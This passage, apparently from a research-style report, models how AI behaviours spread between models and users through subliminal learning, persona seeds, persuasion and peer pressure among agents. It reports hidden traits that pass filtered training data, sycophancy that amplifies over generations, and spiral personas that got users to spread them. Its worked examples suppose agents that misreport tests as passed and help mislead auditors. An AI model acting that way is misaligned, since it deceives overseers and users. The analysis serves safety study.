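Developers train new models on text written by existing ones, so trained-in behaviours can also pass from one model to another, though more slowly. Removing every mention of a behaviour from the text may not stop this, an effect that Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025 and called subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction, but it often favoured the same animal when asked. Unlike subliminal prompting, which biases one conversation, this training changes the weights and so affects every copy of the student.

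How much transfers depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. When they adjusted all the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they froze the weights and trained only the smallest kind of low-rank adapter, a compact set of added numbers, it did so 87% of the time. Full training also produced strong transfer once they used 500,000 sequences. This contradicts an earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which found no transfer with full training and concluded that the effect was an artifact of adapters. The adoption probability therefore depends on the training method and the amount of data, as well as on the teacher that produced the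 data.

Cloud and colleagues also reported that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model, or at least to behave very similarly. Later experiments with larger models mostly support this. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that preferences for three animals did not transfer between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that the transfer of a skill, counting letters, also depended on a shared base. Training only on a highly skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base by about 17 percentage points. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

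Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base helps subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. They used small models whose developers had separately varied the starting weights and the order of the training data, and measured the probability that a student would name the teacher's animal. They trained a control student on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

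| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains in the last column exclude failed runs, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. The largest gains between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

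The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In a separate comparison of small models, pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, so different base models may offer less protection than the number experiments suggest.

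### A reproduction number for model generations

Subliminal learning meets the condition that gave deception trouble earlier, that a new carrier must pass the behaviour on. A student doesn't have to recommend owls to anyone, because the preference affects the numbers it writes. The natural population is then made up of models rather than copies, and time runs in generations. Let xₙ be how often a model in generation n shows the trait. Then

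xₙ₊₁ = ρₙxₙ,

where ρₙ is the fraction of the trait that survives one round of training. If ρ stays below 1 by a fixed amount, the trait fades away.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one trait through ten generations of models. They trained three teachers on text about owls, and each teacher wrote number sequences to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy then wrote the numbers to train the next fresh copy, and so on. The teachers mentioned owls in every response to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 responses. After the first generation, ρ, the ratio of each generation's rate to the previous one's, averaged 0.86 up to the fifth generation and 0.93 from there to the tenth. At 0.93, the rate would halve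 about every ten generations.

These values are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for how much of their teachers' data passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of numbers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 97%. In another chain, so little data passed that the trait never reached the first student.

A chain has one student per teacher, but a popular model may help to train many. If each model's outputs train m successors, the total strength of the trait across all models changes each generation by a factor of

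R_g = mρ.

This is a reproduction number per generation, R_g. With ρ = 0.86, the total grows if m is more than 1.16, even though the trait is weaker in each new model. If every model in Vo and colleagues' experiment had trained two students with the same results, the tenth generation would contain 1,024 models, each mentioning owls about a fifth of the time. A modeller would have to decide whether such weak carriers count. The spread would also be slower than in the worked example. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace even R_g = 2 would mean doubling every two or three months, instead of every 3.5 days.

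When models differ, R_g becomes the largest eigenvalue of a next-generation matrix. Tang and colleagues' results suggest a simple form for this matrix. They paired teachers and students from different stages of a model's original training and found that transfer was close to a teacher factor t multiplied by a student factor s, with a correction for how near the two stages were. Without the correction, a matrix built this way has a largest eigenvalue equal to the sum of s × t over all model types.

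Suppose type A is a strong teacher but a poor student (t = 2, s = 0.2), and type B is the reverse (t = 0.2, s = 2). One carrier of type A produces four carriers of type B and 0.4 of its own type, so the trait spreads quickly at first. It still dies out because the models that acquire it easily are poor at passing it on, which keeps the eigenvalue at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, below 1.

The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how a teacher with one trait altered a student's preference for others, and found that students sometimes picked up a similar trait instead of the original. Counting owl mentions would therefore miss later models that had picked up a preference for a different bird.

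None of this makes a trait grow stronger within a single lineage, which would require a ρ above 1. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested for such growth in seven traits, including sycophancy and misanthropy, without filtering the traits out of the training text. When each generation started from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents showed a clear increase. The increases were fragile. In one setting, a superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and faded when it was trained on 26. Strong growth also tended to ruin the writing, which in one case became strings of lucky emojis.

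The trait grew much more reliably when each generation started from its predecessor's weights. In this version, the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's responses to those of the original model. The inherited weights already contained the trait, and each round of training added to it. Restarting from the original model each time mostly stopped the growth. Roe and colleagues identify sycophancy as a trait likely to be amplified this way, since a developer who keeps updating one model on user ratings may reward agreement every time.

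### What developers choose to build on

Developers influence R_g mainly through m, the average number of successors per model. If the number of models in use stays constant, m is 1 and a trait with ρ = 0.86 slowly disappears. But if models with the trait score better on tests or please more users, developers may build on them more often. If m rises to 1.5, R_g is 1.29 and the trait spreads, although it still weakens at every step. The advantage shrinks as the trait becomes common, because most competing models then have it too.

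*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) includes only inheritance and selection, with no transmission between models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief is assigned one value for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. This is broader than deception as defined earlier, since such a belief need not mislead anyone. The sycophancy in GPT-4o would count as deceptive under Eicher's definition.

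In the simplest version, when test scores are unrelated to real value, the share of beliefs that are deceptive rises from a quarter to about 35%. When scores match real value perfectly, no beliefs are deceptive. Both results follow almost directly from the set-up, because selection favours high-scoring beliefs, and half of those are harmful if the test carries no information about harm.

In a version with three clusters of beliefs, only 10% of beliefs come from the deceptive cluster, yet deceptive beliefs make up 31.8% of the final population. Eicher gave the deceptive and benign clusters the same average test score, 0.7, and the neutral cluster 0.2. The test therefore gives benign beliefs no advantage over deceptive ones, and both gain share from neutral ones. Harm carries no separate penalty, so nothing else limits the deceptive beliefs.

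The two percentages also measure different things. The 10% counts beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, whereas the 31.8% counts every belief with a good score and a harmful effect, including some from the other clusters. If benign and neutral beliefs each made up 45% at the start, removing all the neutral ones would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to 18%. The threefold increase therefore does not measure how strongly selection favours deception.

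Eicher's comparison of remedies depends less directly on the starting assumptions. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the models' average real value. Making test scores track real value more closely reduced deception but also lowered the scores, which a developer might be reluctant to accept. Combining both remedies with random changes in beliefs reduced deception by 8.7 percentage points without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear which parts of the combination were needed.

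The GPT-4o case supports one of Eicher's assumptions and contradicts another. A harmful trait passed the tests, helped by user approval. But once the model was in wide use, the harm became obvious and OpenAI withdrew it within days, so harm did carry a penalty. The assumption that harm carries no penalty is more plausible for behaviours that users can't see, such as concealing a skipped test. For those, the quality of a developer's tests may matter more than how easily one model learns from another.

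### Copies that are vulnerable together

Shared weights also affect spread by contact, because a message that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. The worked example gave all 10,000 agents the same adoption probability, 0.2 per exposure. If half of them instead always ignored the habit and the other half adopted it with probability 0.4, a carrier would still convert two others at the start, so R0 would still be 2. But only 5,000 agents could ever adopt the habit, and the final size would fall from 7,968 agents to 3,984.

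That variation would exist if the company ran many different models, about half of them vulnerable. With a single model, either all the agents are resistant and nothing spreads, or all are vulnerable, in which case R0 is 4 and a spread that takes off reaches about 9,800 agents. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested were all resistant. A new version of the model can also make every resistant agent vulnerable overnight, or the reverse, so an R0 measured before the update may be useless afterwards.

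Copies with the same weights can still behave differently if their prompts differ. Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen model a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, then trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. With the same prompt after training, it mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its responses about animals. With Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them less than 1% of the time. Stored memories can also make copies behave differently, because they give each copy a different context. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memories of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so generally.

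This variety is mostly between companies. Agents that do the same job for one company tend to share a prompt as well as weights, so there would be little variety among the agents in an outbreak inside that company. A prompt can also hide a trait without removing it. When Vo and colleagues replaced the default prompt with an empty one, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 responses, but their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers. Adding this shift to the original model made it mention owls in up to 19% of responses, even with the empty prompt. A company that changes its standard prompt could therefore bring out a hidden behaviour in all its agents at once.

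## People who carry a behaviour between AI systems

Models from different companies have different weights and usually different prompts, but many people use several of them. A chatbot may persuade a user of something, who then posts a prompt or other text online, and strangers paste that text into their own assistants. The behaviour can reach any company's model this way, even if no AI systems communicate directly.

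### A disease with two hosts

A behaviour that needs users to carry it spreads like malaria, with model sessions and users as the two hosts. Let R_mu be the average number of users that one carrying session influences, and R_um the average number of new carrying sessions that one influenced user seeds. The next-generation matrix then has two zeros:

| | From one session | From one influenced user |
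|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 0 | R_um |
| New influenced users | R_mu | 0 |

For a stable mix of a sessions and b users, R_um × b = R0 × a and R_mu × a = R0 × b. Eliminating a and b gives

R0 = √(R_mu × R_um).

The behaviour can spread if the product R_mu × R_um is greater than 1.

A private chat has only one user, so R_mu is the probability that a session turns its user into a carrier, and it can't exceed 1. However persuasive the model is, the behaviour dies out unless each carrier seeds, on average, more than one session used by someone else. Someone who pastes the same prompt into 100 of their own chats seeds 100 sessions but reaches no new users.

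Suppose the company in the worked example blocks all messages between its 10,000 agents, so the habit of misreporting tests can spread only through the programmers who use them. Half of the sessions with the habit convince their programmer that running the tests is a waste of effort, so R_mu = 0.5. One convinced programmer in 20 posts a prompt that tells agents to skip the tests. Twenty colleagues paste it into their agents, and it works on half of those agents. This gives R_um = 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the habit dies out. The table compares this case with two others.

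| | R_mu | Programmers who post | R_um | Product | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Perfectly persuasive agents | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| More programmers post | 0.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

Even if the agents convinced every programmer, the behaviour wouldn't spread, because too few programmers pass anything on. With the original agents, it can spread only if more than one in five convinced programmers post the prompt. Even above this threshold, a spread can die out by chance. In the last row, a spread that starts with one convinced programmer dies out about 90% of the time, usually because that programmer posts nothing.

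People can also keep a behaviour spreading when it would die out among agents alone. Suppose the company allows some messages again, and each carrying session converts 0.8 others directly. In the starting case, programmers add another 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05 new sessions per session. The habit persists because this total is above 1, although neither route would sustain it alone.

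### The "spiral" personas of 2025

In 2025, some Reddit users began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened". They posted long manifestos on behalf of its new persona, often about spirals, recursion and the persona's own awareness. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a manual search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of candidate accounts on Reddit and a few other sites.

Lopez found users sharing two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's assistant. "Spores" are stored descriptions of a particular persona that let it reappear later. Seeds contribute to R_um, while spores mostly preserve a persona for the same user. Users also moved personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

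Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time. This gives a rough estimate of the chance that a pasted prompt works, which is one factor in R_um. The estimate is based on a handful of attempts and on Lopez's own judgement of what counted as a success.

The posts, the seeds and their timing are all on record. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden rise at the start of April, mainly among users of GPT-4o. Activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

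Lopez infers that the personas drove much of the pattern by convincing users to promote them, and calls most cases parasitic because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs. Lopez thinks this most likely emerged without a deliberate plan.

It is also unknown how much of the growth came from seeds, and some of Lopez's own evidence suggests that many cases started without one. GPT-4o seemed to produce these personas unprompted. Some users were upset to find others posting what they had thought were their own private insights, which Lopez reads as a sign that the themes had arisen independently. A sudden rise centred on one model also looks more like the result of an update than of contagion. Lopez suspects an update on March 27, because the sycophantic update in late April came too late to have started the rise.

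The search found people through their posts, so it can't show what share of influenced users passed anything on. It missed anyone who had such a persona and told nobody. The same posts could have come from a small group in which everyone shared or from a group 20 times as large in which one person in 20 did. R_um would be very different in these two cases.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that Lopez examined the texts closely but said little about what the users believed. If they thought they were helping a sentient being in trouble, the commenter argued, then sharing its words was misguided altruism, and the comparison with parasites explains little. The commenter likened it to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader replied that the mechanics of spread can be studied without those details. The commenter answered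 that nobody can predict how far an idea will spread without knowing why people choose to pass it on.

The two-host model supports the commenter on this point, since R_um depends on people's choice to post. If people post because they believe the persona is sentient, persuading them that it isn't would lower R_um without any change to the AI model. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the motive, and that the personas had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, says the parasite comparison has been mostly descriptive so far and asks what it predicts.

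### How persuasive chatbots are, and for how long

Controlled experiments give a better idea of R_mu. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report on nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale of 0 to 100, then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes. AI moved them 12.9 points further towards its side than a chat about something neutral did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points by the same measure. Of the people who first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. These percentages are closer to the inputs of a compartment model than an average shift is, because they measure how many people changed sides.

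The participants had agreed to discuss the policy, which users of an ordinary chatbot may never do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a setting much closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for a month, then randomly assigned them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

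Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations about it, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Low exposure can't explain the whole gap, though, and passing remarks also seem to persuade people much less than a full argument does. If the people who saw no mention did not change at all, the average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

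On a yes-or-no version of the question, Velez and colleagues estimate shifts of 1 percentage point for stealth and 21 for the open conversation. If each point meant one convert per 100 users, R_mu would be 0.01 and 0.21. The behaviour would keep spreading only if each convert led to about five open conversations, or 100 eight-week periods of stealth. Stealth helps a company avoid complaints but makes self-sustaining spread much less likely.

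A user who shares a prompt that starts a persuasive conversation may convert more people than one who shares a copy of the argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than static messages written by the same models.

The decay of these effects gives a recovery rate for influenced users. If a fraction f of an effect remains after t days, the rate is

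γ = −ln(f)/t,

and the average duration is 1/γ. Three experiments that measured opinions again later give quite different answers. For Velez and colleagues, the figures come from a separate test in which a chatbot presented social media favourably, and the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Effect remaining | Implied average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
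| Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% | 41 days |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% | 29–35 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | about 15% | roughly 80–160 days |

If the effect faded at a constant rate and 39% remained after one month, less than 1% would remain after five months. The comparison is loose because the topics and models differed, but it suggests that much of the change fades within weeks and the rest lasts far longer. An SIR model with a single recovery rate would miss the part that lasts.

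Treating this decay as recovery also requires an assumption about how each person's opinion changed. If 39% of the average effect remains, it could be because 39% of the people kept their new opinion and the others went back to their old one, which is what recovery means in the SIR model. It could also be because everyone kept 39% of the change, in which case nobody has fully recovered.

The larger gap in the evidence is about R_um, because these experiments measured what people thought, not whether they passed the argument on. Hackenburg and colleagues did test one real action, and AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But a donation doesn't expose anyone else to the argument. Someone could also hold an opinion for a year and post about it only in the first week, so how long the opinion lasts may greatly overstate how long that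 person is a carrier.

### Dependence on AI as a "cognitive virus"

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, September 2026) proposes an epidemic model of how people come to depend on language models. In this model, AI use spreads from person to person, and people are the only hosts. Users who no longer check what a chatbot tells them are presumably easier to persuade, which would raise R_mu.

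The model has three groups. "Uncoupled" people use language models little or not at all. "Coupled" users rely on them regularly but can still reason and check answers themselves. "Persistently dependent" users have lost an ability they once had, as they would discover without the tool. People can move in either direction between neighbouring groups. For example, training can return dependent users to the coupled group.

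The researchers treat adoption as partly contagious because "people learn from other people", as Tangermann quotes them in *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus* (2026). But the transmission rate also covers employers' requirements and advertising, according to Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026). Both can reach people who don't know any users, so they behave more like spontaneous onset than contact with a carrier.

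The most distinctive assumption is collective reinforcement. Solé told Primary that schools, workplaces and peers reward independent reasoning and give people practice in it. As more people hand their thinking to AI, this support weakens, and those who still reason independently find it harder to continue.

A simpler equation with two groups shows how such support can produce a tipping point. Let D be the share of people who are dependent and A = 1 − D the share who are not:

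dD/dt = βAD − (γ + αA²)D.

The first term is ordinary transmission. Dependent people recover at a basic rate γ, plus an extra rate αA² that represents support from independent thinkers. Squaring A makes this support fall faster than the number of independent thinkers. Apart from D = 0, the share of dependent people stops changing when

αA² − βA + γ = 0.

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1 if α is greater than γ and β lies between 2√(αγ) and α + γ. One solution is a stable level of dependence and the other is the tipping point. Primary reports the same condition on reinforcement for the full model, which can have two stable states once reinforcement exceeds the rate at which people give up the technology.

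With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.4 a year, and a transmission rate β of 0.45, dependence dies out if fewer than 18% of people are dependent, but rises to about 70% if more than 18% are. R0 is β/(γ + α) = 0.9, because at the start nearly everyone is independent and the extra support is at full strength. An R0 below 1 rules out a large spread from a small start, as in the SIR model, but a population already past the 18% tipping point stays dependent.

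Dependence is also harder to reverse than to start. If β rises slowly from a low value, dependence barely changes until β passes 0.5, then jumps to 75%. Lowering β back to 0.45 reduces dependence only to about 70%, and it doesn't collapse until β falls below 0.4. *Wielkie modele językowe jako wirus poznawczy*, an account of the paper on the Polish science site KopalniaWiedzy.pl, describes the same asymmetry in the full model, where removing the pressure that caused the change may not be enough to reverse it.

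In the two-group equation, the tipping point depends on the shape of the support term. If support were proportional to A instead of A², it would cancel part of the transmission, and there would be one threshold and no second stable state. Predicting a tipping point for real users would therefore require measuring how support changes as independent thinkers become rarer.

Solé and colleagues did not fit their model to data. KopalniaWiedzy.pl notes that the paper reports no experiment on the loss of skills and does not say how fast the change would happen, and Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026) calls the transitions illustrative. Figures on how many people use AI would not be enough to fit the model, because coupled and dependent users may use AI equally often. Telling them apart would require testing what people can do without AI and comparing that with what they could do before they used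 it.

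## Behaviours that need several exposures

The SIR model treats exposures as independent, so in the worked example one message converts 20% of agents and two convert 36%. An agent might instead ignore the first colleague who recommends reporting tests as passed, and give in when a second one agrees.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, use the term complex contagion for spread that requires contact with several sources. A simple contagion, such as a cold or the score of a football match, needs only one. The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. A carrier that sends an agent five messages exposes it five times but is still one source. If each message works with a fixed probability, the contagion is simple even when most agents need several messages.

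Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for others to act first. Some actions, such as a strike, are worth taking only if enough people take part. A surprising claim is more credible when several people repeat it. A practice seems more legitimate once friends have adopted it. Finally, excitement builds in a crowd. The first three have plausible equivalents among AI agents. For example, an agent asked to help mislead an auditor has little reason to agree if its colleagues are still writing honest logs.

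Sociologists model such behaviour by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then

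r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Identical copies of a model would not have this range of thresholds. If all 10,000 agents could see one another and each had a threshold of three, the behaviour would not spread from two carriers, but a third would be enough for it to reach every agent.

### Critical mass

Suppose an agent takes up the behaviour only if it hears from two carriers at about the same time. With random mixing, the chance that two colleagues are both carriers is I × I, so new cases are proportional to I² instead of I. Suppose also that agents become susceptible again when they recover, so that S = 1 − I. Then

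dI/dt = βI²(1 − I) − γI.

A carrier keeps the behaviour for 1/γ days on average, so the number of new carriers per carrier is

βI(1 − I)/γ.

This number approaches zero as I approaches zero, so the reproduction number with no other carriers present is zero, however large β is. An operator who tested the behaviour by introducing one carrier would conclude that it can't spread.

Let β = 1 and γ = 0.16 a day. The share of carriers stays constant when I(1 − I) = 0.16, which happens at 20% and at 80%. Below 20%, the critical mass, each carrier produces fewer than one new carrier, and the behaviour dies out. Between 20% and 80%, each produces more than one, and the behaviour grows until 80% of agents have it. Among 10,000 agents, a starting group of 1,900 carriers would disappear, while a group of 2,100 would grow to 8,000.

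The table shows the average number of new carriers per carrier for this equation and for an ordinary SIS model that also settles at 80%.

| Current carriers | Two sources needed | One source needed (R0 = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 4.50 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the SIR and SIS models, the threshold depends only on the rates, so below it even a large group of carriers shrinks. When agents need two sources, a high level is possible only if β is at least 4γ, and the size of the seed then determines whether the population reaches that level. With permanent recovery, the number of carriers still grows only from seeds above 20%, but it eventually falls to zero.

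Carriers that never give up the behaviour need far fewer numbers. Let z be the share of agents that are permanently committed and A the share of all carriers, including them. Only the other carriers recover, so

dA/dt = βA²(1 − A) − γ(A − z).

With the same rates, the behaviour stays rare if z, the share of committed agents, is below about 4.4%. Above that, recruits accumulate until they pass the tipping point, and the share of carriers climbs to just over 80%. About 440 committed agents can therefore push the behaviour past a tipping point that would otherwise take 2,000 carriers to reach. If the 440 later become ordinary agents, the share of carriers stays at 80%.

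Agents need not have such a sharp requirement. Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, built a model that includes both simple and complex contagion. At each time step, an individual meets one other, and if that other is infected, the individual receives a dose with probability p. It remembers doses for T steps and becomes infected when they add up to its own threshold. Let P₁ and P₂ be the chances that one dose and two doses infect a typical individual. The outcome depends on how they compare:

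| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| P₁ is at least P₂/2 | An epidemic threshold, as in the SIR model |
| P₁ is below P₂/2 but at least 1/T | A critical mass that shrinks to zero as p rises |
| P₁ is below 1/T | A critical mass at every value of p |

The SIR model is therefore a reasonable guide unless two exposures are more than twice as effective as one. In the worked example, two exposures convert 36% of agents, which is less than twice the 20% converted by one. If one exposure converted 5% of agents and two converted 40%, the SIR model would be the wrong choice. In one of Dodds and Watts's calculations near the critical mass, a seed of 17.4% died out and a seed of 17.5% grew to 90%. These results are for individuals who recover at once and can catch the contagion again, but the longer *A generalized model of social and biological contagion* reports similar behaviour in many respects when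 recovery brings immunity.

### Measured adoption curves

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how a language model's chance of accepting a claim depends on how many peers accept it. They gave the model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it that k of its 10 invented peers had accepted the forecast and the others had not weighed in, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE. They calculated the probability of ADOPT from the model's scores for the two words. This probability followed an S-shaped curve as k went from 0 to 10, and they defined the threshold as the value of k at which it reached 50%.

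For Qwen2.5-3B, a plausible forecast needed 3 endorsements if the peers were professional meteorologists, but 9.4 if they were people known for spreading rumours. Less plausible forecasts needed more support. For the larger Mistral 7B, with no description of the peers, the thresholds were 2.1 endorsements for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

The instructions that set the agent's character had an even stronger effect. Qwen agents told to be highly trusting accepted a claim after one endorsement, while those told to be sceptical never accepted it. The default instructions described a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. This is close to telling the model to use a threshold, so the S-shape may come partly from the instructions.

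The shape also appears without such instructions. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told models what share of their peers had given the opposite answer to a question, then asked for a final answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, whereas a minority was enough for GPT-4o mini.

The social pressure on an agent depends on both the number and the proportion of its contacts who have adopted a behaviour. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked Mistral 7B to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. They varied how many accounts the agent followed and how many of those had shared a post, and tested each combination 200 times. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20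 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts was more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had, while one with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18.

Whether contagion is simple or complex could depend on the post. When one of three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. For three other posts, on migration and the police, the figure was at most 23%. Two sharers can convert at most 100% of agents, which is less than twice 82%, so the gun post meets Dodds and Watts's condition for an epidemic threshold, at least among agents with three contacts.

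Baumann and Starnini then ran networks of 1,000 such agents, in which an agent reconsidered a post each time another contact shared it. If f(j, k) is the chance of sharing when j of k contacts have shared, the chance that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

This formula predicted the simulations well. Where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post jumped from a seed of about 1.6% of agents to 73%, while the reach of the other posts grew gradually with the size of the seed. With five contacts on average, all four posts had a tipping point, at seeds of between 6% and 21%. Using one averaged curve for every agent put most of the tipping points too low, because agents with many contacts were more willing to share but rare.

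### Clustered and random networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas also let 30 agents influence one another. At each step, they expressed the share of an undecided agent's neighbours that believed the claim as a number out of ten. The agent then adopted the claim with the probability the model gave for that number.

In one experiment, each agent had six neighbours on average and 12% of agents believed the claim at the start. The claim reached an average of 67% of agents on a clustered network, where agents formed a ring and had links to those nearest them, compared with 43% on a random network with the same number of links.

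Overlapping contacts hinder a simple contagion but help spread a behaviour that needs several exposures. Believers who are close together share neighbours, so an undecided agent beside them hears from two or three at once. On the random network, the three or four initial believers are scattered, and most of their neighbours hear from only one. Centola and Macy predicted this effect. Links between distant parts of a network speed up a disease, but an agent who receives an idea through one such link hears it from only one believer.

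Extra contacts can have a similar effect. In the earlier table for simple contagion, adding contacts always increased R0. But if agents respond to the share of their contacts who have adopted a behaviour, it can spread widely only when the number of links falls within a "cascade window", which *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) describes for random networks. With too few links, the behaviour has no path through the network, and with too many, a single adopter is too small a share of anyone's contacts to convert them.

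Clustered networks don't always have the advantage. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that distant links speed up the spread once adoption is somewhat noisy. Language models are noisy in this sense, since their curves rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Banerjee and Moghaddas made their comparison with a forecast of 36°C, close to the tipping point, where the network could affect the outcome most. With Mistral, the gap was smaller, at 83% against 65%.

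### Split outcomes and lasting consensus

For claims near the tipping point, some runs with the same claim and conditions ended with nearly all agents convinced and others with few. A critical mass produces this pattern in a small group because a few chance adoptions can be enough to reach it. An average final size such as 43% may then be close to the result of hardly any run.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether a consensus lasts. They measured a second curve for agents that already believed the claim and could answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then raised the share of permanent believers in steps from zero to 40% and lowered it again. As the share rose, an implausible claim needed considerable pressure to take hold. Once it had, every agent kept believing it as the share fell, even at zero, because all ten of each agent's peers still agreed. The critical-mass equation gives the same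 result when committed agents push the population past the threshold and then become ordinary agents. Removing the agents that started a behaviour may therefore not end it. But nobody in these simulations argued against the claim, so they aren't evidence that a correction would fail.

These results come from 30 agents, two small and fairly old models, and harmless, uncheckable claims about the weather or commuting times. The simulation also had undecided agents answer again at every step, even if nothing had changed. A 10% chance per step becomes 79% over 15 steps, so one persistent neighbour could have much the same effect as several. An agent with one believer among six neighbours also responded as if it had roughly two among ten, although Baumann and Starnini found that the response to the same share changes with the number of contacts.

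### Group size and committed minorities

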